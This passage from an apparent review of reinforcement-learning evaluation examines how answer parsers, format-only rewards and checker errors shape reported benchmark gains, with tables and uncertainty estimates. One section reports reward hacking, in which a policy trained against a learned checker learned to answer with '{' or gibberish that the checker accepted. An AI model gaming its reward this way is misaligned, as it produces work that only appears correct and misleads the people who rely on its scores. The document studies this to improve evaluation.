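| None (untrained model) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Lenient | 46% | 34.3% |
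| Strict tag | 48% | 28.2% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |

The judge gave its lowest scores to the model trained with the most faithful parser. When the researcher compared that model's responses with the untrained model's, nearly all the new errors were arithmetic mistakes, not formatting problems. The last-number run was not the best in either test, though it came second with random sampling, which is how the model writes its rollouts during training.

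This result is weak evidence about which parser makes the best reward. The drop from 46% to 32% is seven problems out of 50, or about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Each reward also had only one run, so another random seed could reverse the order. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most accurate parser will also train the best model.

### How accurate are checkers on harder problems?

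Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on problems from four collections used in reinforcement learning and on a set of general science questions. They used GPT-4o to label whether each extracted answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Because GPT-4o was given the extracted answer instead of the whole response, the results mostly describe errors in comparing answers rather than extracting them.

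The table gives each checker's recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly compares text) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was 98% or higher throughout, so these checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones, especially outside standard mathematics. VERL, the simplest of the three, rejected 22% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1, while Math-Verify rejected 12%.

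False negatives were also more common for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to these problems tend to have more complicated forms. A checker can therefore understate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. Reinforcement learning can create the opposite bias if it teaches a model to write answers in the form that the checker handles best.

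A language model can also make the comparison. Huang and colleagues tested several models on only the difficult cases, the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 51% of the right answers among them (recall), and 84% of the answers it accepted were right (precision). The general-verifier model, which other researchers had trained specifically to check answers, reached 86% recall and 90% precision.

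The team then combined the two approaches by having Math-Verify check each answer first and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model review any that Math-Verify rejected. On DeepscaleR responses, this raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the combined checker, compared with 55.0% when trained with Math-Verify alone.

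### When a better checker makes a worse reward

Huang and colleagues next trained the 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer to judge answers more accurately. Its recall on the difficult cases rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision also improved. But it did worse than the untrained reviewer when used as part of the training reward. The best average score was 55.6%, and training later collapsed.

After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses did not. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long meaningless text, and the reviewer marked these answers as correct. On Skywork-OR1 problems, training with this reviewer averaged 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone.

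The accuracy test missed the weakness because it used responses from models that were not being trained to satisfy the reviewer. During training, the model's responses keep changing and those that earn a reward become more frequent, so even a rare false positive can become common. This is stronger evidence than the parser audit that a checker's accuracy on saved responses does not predict its value as a reward. The weakness also appeared with two other sets of training problems, one of them in general science.

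Checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were generally easier to fool. When Huang and colleagues replaced answers with empty symbols, the trained checker accepted 29.5% of them. The 3-billion-parameter version of *xVerify*, which gives a verdict directly, accepted 0.2%. When that version was the checker in a training run, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

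These errors also affect the format-only control. If a checker accepts "{" as a right answer, the supposed ground-truth reward partly rewards something other than correctness. The difference between a run trained with that reward and a format-only run then no longer measures what the model gained from information about right answers.

### Reading multiple-choice answers

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is one of a few letters. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reading that letter with human readers' judgments. Pattern matching searches the response for a phrase such as "the answer is B". The first-token method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each letter as the next token, without waiting for a full response. The third method uses a language model trained to extract answers, such as xFinder.

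Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strictly a prompt fixes the response format. A strict format makes the answer letter easier to extract but leaves the model less room for free-form reasoning, which can help it choose the right letter.

The first-token method is sensitive to details that would not matter to a human reader. Many prompts end with "Answer:", and the program must treat the space that follows as part of either the prompt or the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense) found that this choice alone changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

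*xFinder* (2024) trained language models to extract answers, as an alternative to the pattern matching in common evaluation programs. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, extracted about 97% of answers correctly on a test set built alongside its training data. A model 16 times larger scored within half a percentage point of that. An error rate of 3% is as large as many of the gains that training papers report.

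A poor pattern can cause much larger scoring errors. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked their models to finish with a line stating the chosen letter, but their first program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response as the answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program recorded one of the rejected options. The original model wrote longer explanations than the fine-tuned one, and on one test this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The advantage disappeared when the program looked for the requested line first.

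### Format errors in leading models

Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) found in *The IOL-AI Challenge* that the parser matters even for stronger models. They tested leading models on five new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Most tasks required a list of answers, and the program compared each line with the reference line in the same position. If a model left out one line, every later answer moved up a place and could be marked wrong.

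The team wrote a parser that removed formatting symbols and item labels and extracted answers from JSON, a structured data format. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and combine exact matches with a measure of partial overlap.

| Model | Original score | Score with the new parser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
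| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

The responses were the same in both columns. Better parsing moved Gemini 3.6 Flash from below GPT-5.6 Sol to above it, and brought GLM-5.2 level with Kimi K2.6, which had been almost 15 points ahead.

The new scores are probably closer to the models' real ability. Members of the olympiad's jury graded two of these models by hand, giving 79.5 points out of 100 to Claude Opus 4.8 and 60.5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both results are closer to the second column than the first, although the jury also gave marks for explanations. But there were only 14 tasks, so one badly formatted list could change a score considerably. The team also wrote some repair rules after seeing the models' outputs, which could favour models whose errors were easy to recognise and fix.

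### Changing the requested format

Changing the prompt can change the response itself, whereas changing the parser only changes how a program reads it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their fine-tuned models scored about 3.0 points below the original on commonsense questions. All twelve versions they had trained showed this deficit, which suggested that training in Greek had damaged an existing ability. But when they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points above the original.

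Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded that the models had not lost their commonsense ability and withdrew their original claim. The 1.7-point lead means little because it amounts to about five questions out of 300. In another of their experiments, changing only the random seed moved a model's average score by 7.7 points.

The reversal does not prove that the parser caused the deficit, because the letter-only prompt also removed the long written reasoning. The fine-tuned models may have reasoned worse at length, or reached the right answer and presented it badly. Scoring the same saved responses with a second parser would help separate these explanations. The letter-only prompt was also unsuitable for some questions. On logic problems with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

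## How to divide a benchmark gain between format and correctness

A strict parser gives a point only when it finds an answer and the answer matches the key, so accuracy is a product:

`accuracy = extraction rate × correctness among extracted answers`

If the parser finds an answer in 60 of 100 responses and 48 of those answers are right, accuracy is 48/100, which equals 60/100 × 48/60. The other 40 responses score 0 whatever they contain.

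Format and correctness can move in opposite directions. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded the model for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness or for the closing answer line required by the prompt, so this was not a format-only reward.

| | Before training | After training |
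|---|---|---|
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Correctness among those responses | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |

Accuracy fell by 43 points because fewer responses included an answer; the answers that remained were no less accurate. The length reward pushed most responses to the 256-token limit, and the answer line came last. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the limit was the only cause or the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

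The rise in correctness among answered questions from 55.6% to 65.7% is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. Only about 35 responses contained an answer after training, which gives a 95% interval of 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but only five responses there had an answer. The 35 answers also came from an unusual mix of questions, with 24 from three of the sixteen tasks. Reweighting the original model's per-task results to match that mix raises its correctness from 55.6% to about 58.5%, so roughly three of the ten points of improvement reflect which questions the trained model still answered.

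### Scoring the same responses twice

A second parser gives another way to divide a gain. Score every response with a strict parser and a lenient one, and call lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy the gap. Strict accuracy is then lenient accuracy minus the gap. Subtracting the base model's figures from the trained model's gives:

`strict gain = reduction in the gap + lenient gain`

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) derives this formula and calls it "an accounting identity, not a causal decomposition of reasoning". It holds for any two parsers, but the gap is easy to interpret only if the lenient parser returns the same answer as the strict one whenever the strict one finds an answer. The gap then consists of answers matching the key that only the lenient parser found. The paper's lenient parser meets this condition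 because it looks for the required marker first and takes the last number only if the marker is missing. If a lenient parser always takes the last number, it can miss a correct marked answer, and the gap then also reflects responses from which the two parsers extract different answers.

The lenient gain can still differ from the real gain in right answers, because lenient parsers make mistakes too. Lenient accuracy equals the true share of right answers plus the parser's false positives minus its false negatives, all as shares of the whole test. Errors that are equally common before and after training cancel out. If a parser misses right answers in 5% of responses both times, those misses don't affect the measured gain. If it misses them in 5% of responses before training and 1% after, the measured gain is 4 points too high. Chang and colleagues therefore also had people read a sample of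 the responses.

### The format share and the format-only fraction

The format share is the part of the strict gain that disappears under the lenient parser:

`format share = (strict gain − lenient gain) ÷ strict gain`

It needs only the saved outputs of the base model and the ground-truth run. The lenient parser has to treat both models alike.

The format-only fraction needs a separate training run:

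`format-only fraction = strict gain from format-only training ÷ strict gain from ground-truth training`

The format share compares two ways of scoring the same outputs, while the format-only fraction compares two trained models, so the two measures can differ, as in the invented results below.

| | Base model | Format-only training | Ground-truth training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate, strict parser | 60% | 98% | 99% |
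| Correctness among extracted answers | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| Strict accuracy | 48.0% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Lenient accuracy | 74.0% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| Gap between the parsers, in points | 26.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Format-only training raises strict accuracy by 28.4 points and ground-truth training raises it by 37.1, so the format-only fraction is 28.4 ÷ 37.1, or about 77%. With the lenient parser, the gain from ground-truth training is only 11.5 points. The other 25.6 points of the strict gain come from a smaller gap between strict and lenient accuracy, so the format share is 25.6 ÷ 37.1, or about 69%.

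The format-only fraction and the format share differ mainly because format-only training adds 3.0 points to lenient accuracy. The lenient parser accepts answers anywhere, so these points don't come from changes in where the answer appears. Perhaps the model now finishes solutions it used to leave incomplete. The format-only fraction includes these points because a reward without information about correctness produced them, while the format share counts all improvement under the lenient parser as correctness, whatever caused it.

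The format-only fraction can also be smaller than the format share. If format-only training had damaged the reasoning and left lenient accuracy at 70.0% and strict accuracy at 69.4%, the format-only fraction would drop to 58%. The format share would stay at 69% because it does not depend on the format-only run.

The format share indicates whether a published gain depends on the parser, while the format-only fraction indicates whether the training needed reference answers.

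### Newly readable answers may be easier or harder

The extraction rate alone can overstate how much of a gain comes from format. In the invented example, ground-truth training raises the extraction rate by 39 points. If 80% of the newly extracted answers were right, as among the base model's boxed answers, better extraction would add 31.2 points. With the trained model's 86%, it would add 33.5. That would be 84% to 90% of the gain, compared with the format share of 69%.

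This calculation is wrong because the base model's unboxed answers are correct less often than its boxed ones. On a test of 1,000 problems, the model boxes 600 answers, of which 480 (80%) are correct. The lenient parser finds 740 correct answers in total, so 260 of the other 400 responses (65%) are correct. Boxing all of those answers would add 26 points, not the 32 implied by the 80% accuracy of the boxed answers.

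Boxing every answer without changing any of them would also lower correctness among extracted answers from 80% to 74%, because the previously unboxed answers are less often correct. The fall from 80% to 78% after format-only training is therefore not evidence of worse reasoning, since the parser now extracts more of those answers.

In real outputs, the answers that a parser misses can be right more often or less often than those it reads. Lyu used language models to recover answers from multiple-choice responses in which the study's more lenient parser had found none. For the base models, about 59% of the 118 recovered answers were right, compared with 64% of the answers the parser had read. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, about 69% of the 159 recovered answers were right, compared with 63% of those the parser had read. With so few recovered answers, both differences could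 be due to chance, but the data don't support assuming that missed answers are like the rest.

Restricting the comparison to problems where the parser can read both models' answers does not solve the problem. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show why in a study of models that revise their own answers. They divide the change in accuracy into three parts:

- the net change in right answers where the parser reads both versions
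- plus the right answers that become readable
- minus the right answers that become unreadable.

This sum is exact, and it also works for comparing a model before and after training. But the group with two readable answers is not a fair sample of the test, because the revision or the training helps determine which responses are in it. In the invented example, the parser can read the base model's answers mostly on problems that the model finds easier. If training improves the reasoning mainly on the other 400 problems, almost none of that improvement appears among the problems with two readable answers.

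Chen and colleagues also found that the direction of the total change can be misleading. Revising an answer seemed to lower accuracy with prompts that often led a model to run out of tokens, but seemed to raise it for the same models and tasks with repaired prompts. Among problems where both the original and revised answers were readable, accuracy changed little with either set of prompts.

To test this explanation, the team took reasoning that the models had already written and forced the models to end it with an answer the parser could read. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change among problems with two readable answers. Extraction therefore explained most of the gap, but a substantial part remained in two of the combinations with the largest effects. Forcing a final answer also makes the model produce new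 output, so the test does not recover exactly what the model would have answered in its original response.

### Format training may do more than change format

The format-only fraction is also hard to interpret causally, because format-only training may also change the reasoning, and not necessarily in the same way as ground-truth training. Dividing the format-only gain by the ground-truth gain treats the first as part of the second, although the gains do not combine that way in training.

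Rewarding format and rewarding correctness can produce some of the same improvement. Suppose format-only training achieves 77% of the ground-truth gain, and training that rewards correct answers in any format achieves 60%. These add up to 137%, so some of the gain must be available from either reward. Subtracting the format-only share from 100% would therefore underestimate what the correctness reward can achieve alone, giving 23% instead of 60%.

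Chang and colleagues measure this other side with a ratio they call gain attenuation. They keep the reward for correctness, remove the requirement to use a particular answer marker, and calculate:

`gain attenuation = 1 − (gain without the marker requirement ÷ gain with it)`

In the invented case above, gain attenuation would be 40%, while the format-only fraction is 77%. Both measure how much format matters, and both could be correct, because each describes what happens when an experimenter removes a different part of the same reward.

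### Uncertainty from the test problems

A test uses a limited number of problems, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for problems marked right or wrong, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of problems:

`standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)`

At 50% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 54%. On the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the standard error at the same accuracy is about 9 points.

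A gain is the difference between two scores, so if the scores are independent, it is more uncertain than either one. Two scores with standard errors of 2.2 points give a difference with a standard error of 3.2. But the base and trained models usually answer the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' marks problem by problem and calculating the standard error from those differences. If the marks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain falls to 2.2 points. This is close to the pattern across many pairs of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of a single score.

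For the format share, the simplest approach is a paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the problems:

1. Draw 500 problems at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. For each problem drawn, keep all four marks together: strict and lenient, for the base model and the trained one.
3. Calculate the format share from these marks.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

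The format-only fraction works the same way, with three strict marks per problem, one for each model. Drawing separate problems for each model would lose the advantage of testing them all on the same problems.

A model may also answer the same problem differently each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on tests of 30 or 40 problems, and recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on such tests.

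Sampling more answers per problem helps less once the choice of problems becomes the main source of uncertainty. In Miller's example, where problem difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per problem reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Wang found that on MATH-500 the variation from sampling answers was usually more than twice that from the choice of problems, so extra answers are especially useful there.

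### Uncertainty from the training runs

Resampling problems shows how a trained model might score on other problems, but not how the score might change if the model were trained again. Reinforcement learning relies on randomly sampled rollouts, so two runs with the same reward can produce very different models. In five separate runs, Chang and colleagues trained the same model to box its answers, then asked for a different marker. Compared with the base model, the share of responses containing the requested marker fell by 74 percentage points in one run and rose by 2.5 in another.

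Variation between training runs matters most for the format-only fraction, which compares two runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured an effect related to the faithfulness of their reasoning. For the objective that rewarded accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives.

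The number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. For a conventional 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate formula is:

`runs of each version = 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference)²`

If the standard deviation is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 44. Few laboratories will repeat an experiment that often. The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

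The format share of the gain between two saved models describes only those models, so measuring it doesn't require training with several seeds. Claiming that a training method usually produces a certain format share requires several runs.

### Ratios become unstable when the gain is small

Dividing by the gain magnifies the noise in the scores. In the invented example, if each reward had only one training run, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the base score had no error, the standard error of the format-only fraction would be about 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around the 77% estimate would then run from about 43% to 110%. Ten runs with each reward would narrow it to roughly 66% to 87%.

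If ground-truth training instead gained 5 points and format-only training gained 3.8, the fraction would still be about 76%. But with one run of each, the uncertainty from random seeds would be larger than the ground-truth gain, so the ratio would be almost meaningless. Reporting both gains in points, not just the percentage, lets readers see this.

The format share has the same weakness. If strict accuracy rises by 2 points and lenient accuracy falls by 1, the share is 150%. A share above 100% means that lenient accuracy fell while strict accuracy rose, and a negative share means that lenient accuracy rose more than strict accuracy did.

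Small gains can also distort an average over several benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark has a strict gain of 30 points and a lenient gain of 6, for a share of 80%. Another has a strict gain of 1 point and a lenient gain of 3, for a share of −200%. The average of the two shares is −60%, although most of the total gain came from format. Lyu avoids this by adding up the gains before dividing:

`pooled format share = sum of (strict gain − lenient gain) ÷ sum of strict gains`

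Here that gives 22 ÷ 31, or 71%. The benchmark with the tiny gain now has little influence.

Lyu also included a comparison in the main result only if the lower end of the gain's 95% interval was at least 2 points. The more lenient parser had to find an answer in at least half of each model's responses, and the models' extraction rates could differ by no more than 20 points, so that a few readable responses from one model could not determine the result. Six of the 46 comparisons that met these conditions had shares above 100%. Lyu kept them because removing comparisons based on their shares would have biased the pooled figure.

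## How much accuracy improves when only the format is rewarded

Rewarding only the format can raise a model's MATH-500 score by 30 points or leave it almost unchanged. On Qwen's smaller mathematics models, published gains range from 14 to 31 points. The format-only fraction, which is this gain as a share of the gain from ground-truth training, ranges from about half to nearly all. On other models, the final score ranges from lower than before training to higher than with ground-truth training.

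Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Two of them, one by Shao and colleagues and one by Xin and colleagues, mainly used the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, by Wang and colleagues, used the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All three studies used GRPO and took training problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics. They prompted these models to put the final answer in a box.

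| | Shao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | 1,209 from DeepScaleR, or just one | 17,000 from DeepScaleR, or 7,500 from MATH |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Format check | A non-empty box | An answer that the grading program can extract | A box containing valid mathematics |
| Training length | 300 steps | Up to 2,000 steps | About 100 steps |

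Each step covers one batch of problems. Shao and colleagues use batches of 64, and the other two teams use batches of 128. The format checks differ mainly in what they accept inside the box. For example, `\boxed{x +* 2}` passes the check for a non-empty box but fails the one for valid mathematics.

The teams also chose their reported scores differently. Shao and colleagues smoothed the score over ten steps and reported the value at the end of training. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on six tests. Choosing the version by its test results makes each of their runs look slightly better than it was.

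### Gains on Qwen's mathematics models

The table gives MATH-500 accuracy, with one training run for each reward in each row.

| Study and training problems | Before training | Format-only | Ground truth | Format-only fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1,209 problems (1.5B model) | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem (1.5B model) | 36.0% | 65.4% | 72.8% | 80% |
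| Shao and colleagues, DeepScaleR (7B model) | 49.4% | 63.2% | 78.5% | 47% |
| Xin and colleagues, DeepScaleR (7B model) | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 92% |
| Xin and colleagues, MATH (7B model) | 50.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 99% |

Format-only training produced a large gain in every row, and ground-truth training always did at least slightly better. In the last two rows, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, since two points on MATH-500 is ten problems, or about one standard error.

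For the 1.5B model, format-only training worked as well with one problem as with 1,209. This makes sense because the format check doesn't depend on the problem, so a model can learn to box its answers by practising on just one.

Missing boxes can't fully explain why ground-truth training outperformed format-only training in Wang and colleagues' results. After format-only training on 1,209 problems, 6% of MATH-500 responses lacked a box. Even if all of these had the right answer outside a box, counting them as correct would raise the score only from 65.0% to about 71%, still below the 73.6% from ground-truth training. On Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, the same assumption raises the format-only score from 17.6% to about 29%, compared with 32.4% from ground-truth training. With one training problem, the two rewards produced similar box rates, but the ground-truth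 run scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500.

But rewarding correct answers does not always add much. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a simplified version of their single problem, which asked only for the cube root of 2,048. With a ground-truth reward, the model averaged 30.0% on the six tests, only 1.3 points more than with format-only training on 1,209 problems. When they instead used all 1,209 problems but gave 90% of them wrong reference answers, the average was similar, at 31.2%.

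Wang and colleagues also train with an entropy term, which encourages varied output and by itself raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as format-only training did. Without this term, format-only training on 1,209 problems still reached 61.4%, so the format reward alone can produce most of the gain.

They conclude from the training curves that format-only training is more sensitive to the entropy term than ground-truth training, but their best scores with one training problem do not show this. Removing the term lowered the six-test average by 1.6 points in the format-only run, from 29.2% to 27.6%, and by 2.4 points in the ground-truth run, from 35.0% to 32.6%. The curves and scores can disagree because reporting the best saved version hides any later decline.

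### When the gain appears

Xin and colleagues attribute roughly 85% of the total improvement from format-only training to the first 15 or so steps, when their format-only run kept pace with ground-truth training. By step 100, that run had barely improved further.

A run by Wang and colleagues with one problem and a ground-truth reward had a similar early phase. They tracked both the share of MATH-500 responses with a box and the accuracy:

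| Training step | Responses with a box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

By step 60, the model had gained 34 of its eventual 38 points and was boxing nearly every answer. Over the next 1,800 steps, it gained another 4 points while boxing answers slightly less often, so the later gain did not come from more boxes. The early gain may not be entirely due to format, since a response may lack a box because the model never finished the solution.

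The gain from format-only training can also shrink. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the format-only run scored 71.4% at step 150, but its smoothed score at step 300, the end of training, was 63.2%. Some of this 8-point difference could be noise in the single measurement at step 150, but probably not all of it. Over the same period, the ground-truth run hardly changed, from 78.2% to 78.5%, and the run with random rewards rose from 65.0% to 70.8%, overtaking the format-only run.

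This may help to explain why different versions of the study report different results:

| Version | Format-only gain | Ground-truth gain | Format-only fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First figures, in the Interconnects post | 19.8 points | 24.6 points | 80% |
| Another early abstract | 16.4 points | 28.8 points | 57% |
| June 2025 version, step 150 | 22.0 points | 28.8 points | 76% |
| June 2025 version, step 300 | 13.8 points | 29.1 points | 47% |

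Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who questioned the base-model scores in several such studies, quote the abstract in the second row. The caption of an early chart by Shao and colleagues gives the training length as 150 steps, while the June version gives 300. The abstract of their February 2026 revision keeps the gains from random and ground-truth rewards but omits the gain from format rewards. Anyone citing a format-only result from this study should name the version.

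The June version also appears to contain a copying error. The text lists gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points on the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a test easier than AIME, from format, incorrect and random rewards respectively. These are the same as the MATH-500 gains, so they can't be relied on as AMC results. The study also reports that all its rewards improved the AMC score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B within the first 50 steps.

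### Other base models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Format-only training clearly improved both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which started at 41.6% (7B) and 3.0% (1.5B) on MATH-500. It generally did not help the Llama and OLMo models. OLMo2-7B had plenty of room to improve from its starting accuracy of 9.0%, but only the ground-truth reward produced a substantial gain. Its instruction-tuned version started at 21.4% and got worse with format-only training.

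Xin and colleagues found much larger gains outside the Qwen family. They tested six models after training on DeepScaleR problems, using the same prompt for all of them. The last column below shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023; the other columns are for MATH-500 alone.

| Base model | Before training | Format-only | Ground truth | Format-only fraction | Fraction, three-test average |
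|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% | 89% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 95% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 31.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% | 83% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% | 123% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 51.4% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 6% | 44% |

OctoThinker-8B is a Llama 3.1 model with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning. It gained 28 points from format-only training, so a Llama model can benefit greatly from such training. This does not directly contradict Shao and colleagues' results, because their Llama models lacked the extra preparation and received no instruction to use a box.

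DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 5 points more from the format-only reward than from the ground-truth reward. One possible reason is that the grader accepted almost none of its answers at the start, so few groups of rollouts would have earned any ground-truth reward to learn from. But there was only one run with each reward, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from Mistral, is the clearest case of format-only training failing on MATH-500, where it gained 0.6 points, or three problems. On AMC 2023, however, its accuracy rose from 19.3% to 27.7%, close to the 30.1% from ground-truth training. The same pair of runs can therefore have very different format-only fractions on two tests.

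Xin and colleagues then added a reward for moderate length, which also didn't use reference answers. This brought Mathstral-7B to 62.8% on MATH-500, slightly above ground-truth training, so the lack of reference answers alone does not explain why the model failed to improve with the format-only reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the length reward raised the three-test average from 51.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for ground-truth training.

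They report that training with format and length rewards together reaches over 90% of the performance of ground-truth training on every model. This percentage compares final scores, not gains, so it looks stronger when the base model is already good. On the three-test average, Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 56.2% before training and 64.5% after ground-truth training, so the untrained model already reaches 87% by this measure. With the format and length rewards it scored 62.7%, which is 97% of the ground-truth score but only 78% of the gain.

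### Harder and newer tests

Format-only training usually captures less of the gain on harder problems, at least in Wang and colleagues' experiment. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 1,209 training problems:

| Test | Before training | Format-only | Ground truth | Format-only fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% | 79% |
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
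| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 68% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 15% |
| Average | 17.6% | 28.7% | 35.9% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues asked each AIME question eight times, for 240 answers per test. The 0.8-point gain on AIME 2025 is therefore about two more correct answers. The Minerva Math result is more informative because the test has 272 problems and the scores under the two rewards differ by almost 15 points.

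The other two studies found larger AIME 2024 gains with the 7B model. Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.3 points from format-only training and 15.3 from ground-truth training. In Xin and colleagues' test, each reward raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, but that is only three more problems solved, with one attempt per problem.

The AIME 2025 competition took place after all these models were released, so they cannot have memorised its answers. Shao and colleagues found that ground-truth training clearly did better there than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. They suggest that those other rewards mostly bring out knowledge from earlier training, which is less useful on unfamiliar questions. *Checking the Checkers* makes the related point that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

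Leaked test answers explain Xin and colleagues' results less well. On AIME 2025, format-only and ground-truth training both raised their model's score from 3.3% to 16.7%, or from one problem to five. They also considered leaked answers unlikely on Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. The average across the three benchmarks rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format-only reward and to 16.3% with ground truth, so the format-only reward produced about 85% of the ground-truth gain. Leaked test answers are therefore unlikely to account for all of the format-only gain on Qwen models.

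The model could probably solve most MATH-500 problems before training. When Xin and colleagues allowed 64 attempts at each problem, both the base model and the format-only model solved 94.0% at least once, and the ground-truth model solved 94.4%. Training mostly made the model more likely to succeed on a single attempt.

### Instruction-tuned models

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with their confidence reward and, separately, with a format-only reward, to show that the confidence reward teaches more than format. They trained and tested on the same questions, except on GSM8K, but neither reward used the correct answers.

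| Instruction-tuned model | MATH-500 before training | Format-only | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8% | 55.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4% | 75.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% |

The average gain was 1.9 points with the format-only reward and about 5 with the confidence reward. This supports the paper's claim, although the confidence reward was only 0.9 points better for the last model. The comparison has no ground-truth run, so it does not give a format-only fraction.

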